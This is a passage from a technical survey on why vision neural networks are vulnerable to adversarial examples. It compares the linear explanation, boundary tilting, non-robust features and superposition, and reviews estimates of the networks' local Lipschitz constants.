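For a single straight step to work, the gradient must also keep its direction. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step is enough in random two-layer networks. Their ReLU result covers hidden layers from somewhat wider than the input up to a width almost exponential in a small power of $n$. They showed that over distances well below $\|x\|$, the gradient changes by only a vanishing fraction of its length, which they regarded as theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to other activation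 functions and to any width that grows with the number of inputs.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the same for any fixed depth, as long as the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. They also showed that the result requires some limit on depth, because if depth grows as a suitable power of $n$, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, and a constant function has no adversarial examples.

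These theorems describe what happens as networks become very large and don't give usable numbers for real ones. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer to have at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is a constant. Even with $C=1$, one hidden layer and a largest width of 150,528, that is about $10^{258}$ units. The number actually needed is presumably far smaller, since Sabour and colleagues found the late layers of ordinary-sized random networks just as easy to move as those of trained ones.

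Until recently the theorems also didn't cover convolutional networks, the kind used in most work on optimized inputs. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that nearby adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth. The proof rotates the input and relies on a geometric fact about high dimensions, rather than on linearity: if a fair share of the rotated inputs fall in each class, almost every one lies close to the other class. The proof doesn't show how to find the adversarial example, and it doesn't establish anything about the slope.

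In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that for random convolutional networks, one gradient step of about $\|x\|/\sqrt n$ flips the sign of the output with a probability of at least 95%, provided that most pixel values are not close to zero. Over a ball of that size, the gradient changes by no more than a third of its guaranteed minimum length. The theorem requires a fixed depth, layers that don't widen too quickly and a smooth activation function. The last requirement excludes the ReLU, though they expect the result to hold there too.

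### Does sensitivity grow with image size?

If the sensitivity comes from many small contributions, larger images should be easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a broad family of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, with standard random weights. The typical Euclidean length of a class score's gradient doesn't depend on the number of inputs $n$, but the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which determines the effect of a sup-norm perturbation, grows like $\sqrt n$. They assumed that each ReLU cuts off half of its inputs independently of the weights, and that the weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated. The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that ResNets use. Average pooling weakens the effect of input size.

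Training breaks these assumptions, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size, with the same number of parameters. After training, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the cost's gradient still grew like $\sqrt n$, and the networks became easier to attack, although their accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same.

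The copied pixels added no information, and a network could have split each original weight evenly among the copies, leaving the sum of absolute weights unchanged. Ordinary training evidently didn't produce this even split. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, likewise found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs grows, across various image datasets and architectures. They left open whether the cause lies in the networks or in the way data spread out in many dimensions. The results with copied pixels suggest that it lies in the networks, at least for CIFAR-10, because the pictures were the same at every size.

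### Two-layer networks after training

Proofs about trained networks are harder, and most concern networks with a single hidden layer. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-class problems in which the training examples all have length $\sqrt n$ and are nearly perpendicular to each other. They proved that some two-layer ReLU network classifies every example correctly and tolerates perturbations of length comparable to $\sqrt n$. But if training by gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings the loss to zero, it converges to a network that tolerates much less. With $m$ examples split fairly evenly between the classes, adding one fixed perturbation of length about $\sqrt{n/m}$ to the examples of one class and subtracting it from those of the other flips the network's label for every example.

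They illustrated this with $n$ examples that each lie on a different axis of the input space, half of them in each class. One network gives each example its own neuron, with a threshold high enough to keep that neuron off for all the other examples. Changing the network's prediction for an example then takes an input change of length at least $\sqrt n/2$, which is 50 when $n = 10{,}000$. A second network has no thresholds and weights half as large. It classifies the examples equally well, and training favors small weights. But each example now sits exactly at the point where all the other neurons switch on. For any $n$, a change of length 2.8 can slightly activate every neuron of the opposite class, and their combined output exceeds that of the correct neuron.

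The failure comes from many small contributions adding up, as in the linear explanation, but here they come from neurons instead of pixels. Each example lies right where neurons switch on, so the slope isn't steady and the network reacts differently to a change than to its reverse. The result therefore supports the linear explanation's claim that small contributions add up, but not its assumption of a steady slope.

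The proof also has narrow conditions. It allows only about $\sqrt n$ random examples, up to a logarithmic factor. In experiments on synthetic data, Vardi and colleagues used up to $n^{1.5}$ examples and still found one small perturbation that flipped at least 92% of the labels. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

Training sometimes favors robust networks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyzed a network of two ReLU neurons with two training examples, at −1 and 1 on a line. Gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary, which is halfway between them, but after $t$ steps the remaining gap has shrunk only in proportion to $1/\ln t$. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. They also cite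 a proof by Min and Vidal that two-layer networks with a modified ReLU reach robust solutions when the data form clusters.

### A steep but steady slope

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, and Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity is not a sufficient explanation, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) recounts. But if the linear explanation does hold for a unit such as channel 143, its local Lipschitz constant is large, particularly in the sup norm, yet one gradient describes its response to every small change. Reversing a perturbation reverses its effect, and the effects of two perturbations add. A perturbation perpendicular to the gradient has almost no effect, however strongly the unit reacts to others of the same size. This makes the unit's response to small changes easier to predict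 than that of an erratic unit.

The steadiness has a limited range even in theory. According to Bubeck and colleagues, a random two-layer network is essentially linear over distances well below the length of the image vector, but its behavior may be very complicated over distances comparable to that length. Adversarial perturbations fall well within the nearly linear range, whereas two unrelated photographs are usually much further apart.

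## Does the linear explanation hold in trained networks, and what are its rivals?

The linear explanation combines two claims, both of which critics have disputed. The first is that a linear function becomes sensitive simply by having very many inputs. The second is that trained networks are nearly linear over the distance an adversarial perturbation covers.

### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

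*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects that Goodfellow and colleagues considered the shift in a unit's activation without comparing it to the activation itself. If an image gains pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the shift and the activation both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so their ratio stays the same.

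They tested this with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They trained one SVM on 28 by 28 images of 3s and 7s and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both misclassified 2.7% of the test digits. Raising the error rate to 99% required perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, both perturbations change each pixel by about 0.16, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

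This seems to conflict with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results for enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but probably because the models were trained differently. An SVM penalizes the sum of squared weights, and this penalty is smallest when the weight is split evenly among copies of a pixel. The convolutional networks did not split it evenly. Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio also depends on the weights lining up with the image, and with random weights the ratio grows.

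Their other classification problem produces no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. Moving an image along the weight vector to the decision boundary turns the right half gray, and moving it the same distance again turns a right half that started black to white. The classifier changes its label at the same point a person would, even though it has 10,000 inputs.

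Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the MNIST results were very relevant to deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier of 3s and 7s are easy to see and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise.

### Tilting toward directions that images rarely use

A rival to the linear explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate two classes of real images well and still run very close to those images.

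For a linear classifier they measured this by an angle. Let $b$ be the direction from one class's average image to the other's, let $c$ be the classifier's weight vector, and let $\delta_c$ be the angle between them. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, which lie a distance $D$ apart, then each average lies at a distance of

$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\delta_c$$

from the boundary. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, this distance shrinks to zero.

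A large angle need not harm accuracy. Suppose the images vary with variance $v_\perp$ along the classifier's current direction and with a much smaller variance $v_z$ along some other direction $z$. For Gaussian data, tilting the weight vector toward $z$, from an angle $\theta_1$ to an angle $\theta_2$, changes the label of a fraction

$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

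of the images. With $v_\perp=1$ and $v_z=10^{-6}$, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the labels. If the class averages differ only along the original direction, the same tilt brings them about six times closer to the boundary.

Tilting the boundary can be useful, because a direction along which images barely vary may still help to separate the classes. But an SVM with too little regularization used such directions to fit accidents of its training set, which resulted in strong adversarial examples.

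All of these classifiers are exactly linear, so the objection is compatible with a steep but steady slope. But it refutes the claim that linearity and many inputs are enough to produce adversarial examples. A linear unit is unusually sensitive because of its weight along directions in which photographs hardly vary, so its responses to photographs would reveal very little of that weight.

### Counting the linear regions on the way

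Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks are linear between an image and its adversarial version. They followed the straight line between the two images through the network, one layer at a time, and marked every point where the input to some ReLU crosses zero. The network is exactly linear between neighboring marks, so the marks give every linear region along the line without sampling.

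The line between the two images passed through many regions, whereas the strictest form of the linear explanation would place both images in the same one. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted regions per unit of distance toward the fast gradient sign example and in a random direction. They compared a standard network with one trained on PGD attacks and one trained with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness. The medians were as follows.

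| Dataset | Training | Adversarial ÷ random direction | Standard network ÷ this network, adversarial direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 1.36 | – |
| MNIST | PGD | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.98 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 1.78 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.84 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 1.67 | 3.37 |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial direction crossed well over 1.5 times as many regions as a random direction for every training method. On MNIST the difference was smaller, and there was none for the DiffAI network. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. The results for DiffAI on both datasets and for PGD on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, but on MNIST the PGD-trained network had slightly more regions than the standard one.

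They recognized that the strict form of the linear explanation is too strong, because a path could cross hundreds of regions while the network stayed nearly linear along it, if the gradient hardly changed from one region to the next. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the path, giving more weight to regions that covered more of the path. The average error was over 250%, which they took as further evidence against the linear explanation.

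### How much linearity does the explanation need?

The count of regions is weak evidence, as another experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur indirectly shows. They followed lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images in three networks, where the lines crossed about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 regions on average. Yet they needed only about 140, 150 and 270 evenly spaced gradients to estimate, to within 5%, each pixel's contribution to the change in output. These figures exclude images that required more than 1,000 gradients. Most of the crossings evidently made little difference, or their effects averaged out.

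The 250% error is harder to dismiss, but it too measures more than the explanation requires. The change in a unit's activation along a perturbation $\delta$ is

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\int_0^1\nabla f(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt,$$

which depends only on the part of the gradient that points along $\delta$. Suppose that just after leaving the image, the gradient gains an extra component that is perpendicular to $\delta$ and 2.5 times as long as the original gradient. The error is then 250%, yet the starting gradient still predicts the change in activation exactly. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random change in the gradient would be nearly perpendicular to $\delta$.

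An error of this size rules out local linearity in the full sense, so a second perturbation could have quite a different effect after the first than on the original image. The error is still compatible with the weaker claim that a unit responds roughly in proportion to the distance moved along the adversarial direction. Even this claim has limits, since the late layers of Zhang and colleagues' standard network responded much less than proportionally to a larger perturbation.

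### Robust networks are the more linear ones

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly lowers the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its gradient changes with the input. This makes the network behave much more linearly. If networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, robust networks should instead be less linear.

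They also derived how curvature limits robustness. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, $\nu$ its largest curvature in any direction, and $c$ the increase in loss that causes an error. If a quadratic approximation holds, the smallest perturbation $r^*$ that causes the error satisfies

$$\|r^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With $c$ and $\|g\|$ both equal to 1, the guaranteed distance falls from 1 with almost no curvature to 0.36 when $\nu=10$ and 0.13 when $\nu=100$. So a small gradient at the image gives little protection if the gradient grows quickly nearby. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) found that decision boundaries near data points are flat along most directions, so the curvature may be confined to a few.

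Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, turned this relation into a training method. For a loss $\ell$, they measured the worst failure of the linear approximation within the permitted perturbation size:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

A permitted perturbation $\delta$ can raise the loss by at most $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$, where $\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$ is the linear approximation's largest error over all permitted perturbations. Qin and colleagues therefore penalized both terms during training, computing the first for the perturbation where the approximation is least accurate. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, their network classified 47% of attacked images correctly, a record at the time.

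These studies measured the loss, which can curve even when the units don't. For example, if a linear score $s$ has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, the slope of the loss grows fiftyfold as the probability of the correct class falls from 99% to 50%, while the slope of the score stays constant. High curvature in the loss is therefore poor evidence that a standard network's units are erratic, though low curvature suggests that a robust network's units are steadier.

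Single-step attacks also give mixed evidence. Their success against standard networks supports near-linearity, but networks trained against weak attacks that need little computation often resist those attacks and fail against stronger ones. As Qin and colleagues explain, researchers often attribute this to a loss surface that has become highly nonlinear near the training images. The gradient is then a poor guide to the adversarial examples that still exist. Networks can thus be vulnerable without being nearly linear, and robust networks are often closer to linear than vulnerable ones. A nearly linear network is vulnerable because of the size and direction of its slope, and the linear explanation doesn't explain why training produces that slope.

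### Sensitivity to patterns that predict the label

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that networks rely on *non-robust features*, patterns in the input that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy tends to use them because they improve its predictions.

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the output of some pattern detector, shifted so that its average is zero. The pattern predicts the label if $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]>0$. It is non-robust if an attacker can wipe out that correlation:

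$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\le 0.$$

For a linear detector with weights $w$, the attacker can lower the correlation with the label by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, the same worst-case shift as in the linear explanation. The detector is non-robust if this shift is at least as large as the original correlation. The non-robust feature explanation is thus compatible with the linear one, and it adds that training produced these weights because they help to predict the label.

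The best-known evidence is an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images toward a wrong class, labeled them as that class and trained a network on them. The network then classified ordinary images correctly. A picture of a dog that has been perturbed toward "cat" and labeled "cat" still looks like a dog, so whatever the network learned about real cats must have come from the perturbation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list this experiment among the facts that a theory of adversarial examples should explain.

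On this account, a unit's sensitivity to tiny changes is systematic. If a tiny change raises the activation of channel 143, it probably adds a faint pattern that accompanies dog fur in real photographs. The unit would respond to that pattern in photographs too, so two pictures of fur that look the same to a person might activate it differently. But since the pattern usually accompanies visible fur, describing the unit as responding to fur would still be right most of the time.

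### Interference between unrelated features

*Superposition* provides a rival account. A layer with $d$ units can represent more than $d$ features if it gives each one a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. A layer's activations are then a sum $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, scaled to length 1. Reading off feature $j$ gives

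$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Such overlap is unavoidable in many classifiers. ResNet-18, for instance, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from only 512 numbers.

The arrangement works because an ordinary image contains only a few of the features. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1. A photograph that contains two of them at full strength adds at most 0.2 to the reading, which a ReLU with a suitable threshold removes. An attacker who changes all 100 by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the reading, adds 1.0. Many small changes add up as they do in the linear explanation, but the changes are to features instead of pixels.

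*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed a link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples. In small networks trained to compress and reconstruct artificial features, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, apart from a dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In the two networks they compared, average interference was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. However, some robust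 networks withstood attack better than their level of superposition would suggest, so the amount of superposition can't be the only factor.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation should succeed. Their network receives evidence for several classes, squeezes it through a narrow layer with weights $W_e$, and picks the class with the most evidence. If $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions along which it reads the source class and the target class, the perturbation that best raises the target's score relative to the source's is

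$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the narrow layer had only two units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. This network is linear, so the result supports Tanay and Griffin's point that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples.

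### Does superposition explain attacks on real networks?

Nobody has a good way to control superposition throughout a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it. They took versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to withstand perturbations of different sizes and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. When limited to the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

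Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, because it could also fall if a robust network represents less about each image, even if its features overlap just as much. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead estimates the effective number of features from how an autoencoder's activity is distributed among them, so that weak and rare features count for less. By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition. The number of features rose to as much as twice the original in networks that distinguished two classes, and fell by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the late layers disappeared in a version a quarter as wide.

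Both studies may be right, because harder tasks and narrower networks shifted the effect toward fewer features, and ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10. Still, if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, it would be hard to explain why a network becomes more robust while its late layers represent several times as many features. However, the feature count depends on how well the autoencoder was trained and is reliable only for comparisons.

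Stevinson and colleagues manipulated superposition in real image classifiers by placing a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. They then used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect every class other than the source and the target, and compared these predictions with the actual effects. The following results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 2/255.

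| Width of narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with predicted effects | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Where the class directions overlapped strongly, the overlap predicted the side effects of an attack very well. But reducing the overlap by a factor of five hardly improved accuracy under attack. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with the narrowest layer, compared with about 15% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to show that the vulnerability isn't just a result of reduced capacity. The figures also suggest that overlap in the final layer influences attacks but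 isn't the main reason they succeed. Interference in earlier layers, which the narrow layer doesn't control, could be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, and allow that other causes may matter more in some networks.

### Which explanations can hold together?

Most of these explanations are compatible. A unit can respond almost in proportion to a growing perturbation, as the linear explanation requires, while its gradient points along directions in which photographs hardly vary, as Tanay and Griffin proposed. The gradient may point that way because of non-robust features, superposition or overfitting, and Tanay and Griffin's distinction between useful and useless tilting allows for all three.

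One perturbation can also combine predictive patterns with interference. In the formula of Stevinson and colleagues, the perturbation adds evidence for the target class through patterns that really do predict it. Through interference alone, it also changes the evidence for any other class whose direction overlaps unequally with those of the original and target classes. This could explain why networks learn something true from wrongly labeled adversarial images. Gorton and Lewis offer a similar explanation, in which the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits.

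For any single component of a perturbation, though, the two accounts imply different things about photographs. If channel 143 is sensitive to a faint pattern that accompanies fur, photographs will contain that pattern in varying amounts, and the activation will vary with it. If the channel is instead sensitive because a hundred unrelated features overlap with fur, the same effect would require many of those features at once, and few photographs contain that many.

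## How large are the local Lipschitz constants of vision models?

The explanations in the previous section disagree about where a unit's steep slope comes from, and none of them gives its size. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and impractical for large networks, so researchers rely on upper bounds, which are usually far too high, and lower bounds, which miss any steep spot that wasn't sampled. For one ImageNet classifier, the two bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude.

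### Ways of measuring, and their errors

A function with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how each method goes wrong:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The function is 0 for negative $x$, rises with a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. Its global Lipschitz constant is therefore 1. Around $x=5$, the local constant is 0 for any radius up to 4, because the function is flat above $x=1$.

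Multiplying the norms of the layers, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet, gives an upper bound of 2. The first layer copies $x$ into both ReLUs, so its weight matrix is a column of two ones, with a norm of $\sqrt2$. The second layer subtracts one ReLU's output from the other's, so its matrix is the row $(1,-1)$, also with a norm of $\sqrt2$. The product is twice the true global constant, and it is still 2 at $x=5$, where the true local constant is 0. When both ReLUs are on, their outputs rise at the same rate, and the subtraction in the second layer cancels the change. The product doesn't account for this cancellation because each norm is computed from one layer alone.

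Gradients at sampled inputs can underestimate the Lipschitz constant but not overestimate it. In the example, the gradient is 0 at $-2$, 3 and 5, and the estimate stays at 0 until a sample falls between 0 and 1. Another option is to divide the difference in output between two samples by the distance between them, which gives 1/5 for $-2$ and 3. This can't overestimate the constant either, because it averages the slope over the whole distance. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) estimated the constant of a small trained network as 19.4 from the gradients at the training examples, but only 8.8 from pairs of the same examples.

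An attack-style search looks for the nearby input with the highest ratio of output change to input change, usually by following the gradient of that ratio. The ratio it finds is attained by an actual input, so it is a valid lower bound on the local constant, but the search may miss a steeper direction. In the example, the local constant around $x=1.5$ with a radius of 1 is 0.5, and the ratio reaches this value at $x=0.5$. A search that starts close to 1.5 gets a gradient of zero, so it never leaves the flat part.

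Computing a local Lipschitz constant exactly requires the slope in every linear region. The example has three regions, but a single layer of $m$ ReLUs has up to $2^m$ on/off combinations. According to *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (Avant and Morgansen, 2020), exact methods are practical only for very small networks.

They developed a compromise that gives a guaranteed upper bound for one image and one perturbation size. For each ReLU in a layer, they calculate the highest input it could receive. If that is below zero, the ReLU outputs zero throughout the region, and they can delete its row from the weight matrix $A$ before taking the norm. Smaller perturbations switch on fewer ReLUs, so they also divide the region into nested ones and average the norms:

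$$\|A\|\ \ge\ \|\bar RA\|\ \ge\ \sum_i\Delta\beta_i\,\|\bar R_iA\|\ \ge\ L.$$

Here $\bar R$ keeps only the rows for ReLUs that could be on somewhere in the region, $\bar R_i$ does the same for the $i$-th nested region, and $\Delta\beta_i$ is the share of the radius that this region adds. Multiplying the result by the perturbation size gives the largest perturbation that can reach the next layer, and the procedure is then repeated for that layer.

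In the example, this bound is correctly 0 within a radius of 0.5 around $x=-1$, where both ReLUs stay off. Around $x=5$ both stay on, so no row can be removed and the bound is still 2. The method removes inactive ReLUs but doesn't account for cancellation between layers. Computing the bound took 72 minutes for AlexNet on a desktop graphics card, compared with two seconds for a small MNIST network. The bounds were well below the product of the layer norms for small perturbations and approached it for large ones.

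### Three estimates for AlexNet

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied three of these methods to AlexNet. They treated all the features of the last convolutional layer as a single vector and measured changes in both the input and this output with the Euclidean norm. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the constants would be 255 times larger, because the same change in an image would be 255 times smaller numerically.

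| Method | Pixels from 0 to 255 | Pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2,510 | 640,000 |
| Steepest slope at any of 500 photographs | 1.44 | 367 |
| Largest ratio among a million random pairs of photographs | 0.0073 | 1.9 |

To find the slope at a photograph, they recorded which ReLUs and pooling inputs were active, deleted the rest from the weight matrices, multiplied the reduced matrices together and took the norm of the product. Unlike the product of the separate norms, this norm accounts for cancellation between layers. It is exact for the linear region that contains the photograph.

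The product of layer norms is about 1,700 times the steepest slope found. Zou and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind partly to ReLUs and max pooling, which tend to shrink differences. When they removed the ReLUs, the largest ratio between two photographs rose about 12-fold in AlexNet and 23,000-fold in GoogLeNet.

The steepest slope is about 200 times the largest ratio between two photographs. Zou and colleagues infer from this that the steepest direction varies from photograph to photograph and that the steep slope continues for only a short distance. They also followed the steepest direction away from a photograph and found that the ratio was highest for the smallest changes. But the gap between the steepest slope and the largest ratio is weak evidence that AlexNet's features respond erratically, because even an exactly linear function could show a large gap if the differences between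 photographs don't point along its gradient.

The slope also depends on the kind of image. It ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6 (on the scale from 0 to 255), with a similar spread among photographs of a single class, tench. For images of random noise, it clustered around a much lower value. An estimate based on noise images would therefore understate AlexNet's sensitivity near photographs.

To test whether these slopes matter for classification, Zou and colleagues moved 50 photographs along their steepest directions until AlexNet changed its label. This typically took a Euclidean distance on the order of 1,000, or about 4 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. That distance is roughly 1% of the image's Euclidean norm.

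### How the slope changes with training and width

Khromov and Singh studied networks that were not trained to be smooth. At each training image, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the class scores. Its norm is the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change to that image. The largest norm over the training images gave a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the product of the layers' norms gave an upper bound.

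Both bounds grew during training. In a network with 256 hidden units, trained on a one-dimensional relative of MNIST, the lower bound rose 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound rose 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. Part of this growth could reflect larger class scores, which the usual classification loss encourages. But the bounds also grew with a squared-error loss, which ties the scores to fixed targets. Most of the slope of these networks therefore arose during training, so theorems about random networks can't explain its size.

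In fully connected networks with 64 units per hidden layer, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant after training also increased with depth, growing roughly with the square of the number of hidden layers from two layers upward. Before training, the bound fell as the networks became deeper.

Khromov and Singh also found this growth in a ResNet-50 that they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training set) and measured at 200,000 training images. In the last third of training, the lower bound grew roughly with the square root of training time and the upper bound roughly with the seventh power. The upper bound was about $10^{27}$ before training began. By the end it exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude and was too large to place a practical limit on any unit.

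For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, only the lower bound could be computed, at 50,000 images, and it showed the same growth. The product of layer norms doesn't exist for this network because the attention layers, which combine information from different image patches, multiply functions of the input together and can become arbitrarily steep when inputs are arbitrarily large. Pixel values have a limited range, so the constant over actual images is still finite, but this method can't compute it.

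When Khromov and Singh widened convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both bounds on the slope rose and then fell, as did the error on test images. The peak came roughly where the network had as many parameters as there were training images. A common explanation is that a network with barely enough capacity to fit every training image has no freedom to do so smoothly, while a wider network does. They saw a similar rise and fall in fully connected networks and in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10.

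The following figures for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern and include a test of whether the lower bound misses steep spots near the training images. Khromov and Singh used PGD to perturb each image, limiting the perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, and recomputed the Jacobian at the perturbed image. They also divided the change in the class scores by the size of the perturbation.

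| Channels in the first layer | Steepest slope at original images | Steepest slope at perturbed images | Largest change in scores ÷ perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

Perturbing the images changed the highest slope by no more than 6%. At every width, the value in the last column is about 80% of the value in the first column of slopes, so the network can maintain most of its steepest slope over a whole adversarial perturbation. This is roughly what the linear explanation predicts, although the highest values in different columns may come from different images.

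### Do the lower bounds miss much?

Khromov and Singh argue that the true constant near the data lies close to their lower bound. They could check this almost completely in a problem with only two inputs, where they trained a network on 45 points from three classes and computed its slope at a million points across the input square. The steepest slope was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and an upper bound of 389. The slope was highest near the boundaries between the classes, which run close to the training points.

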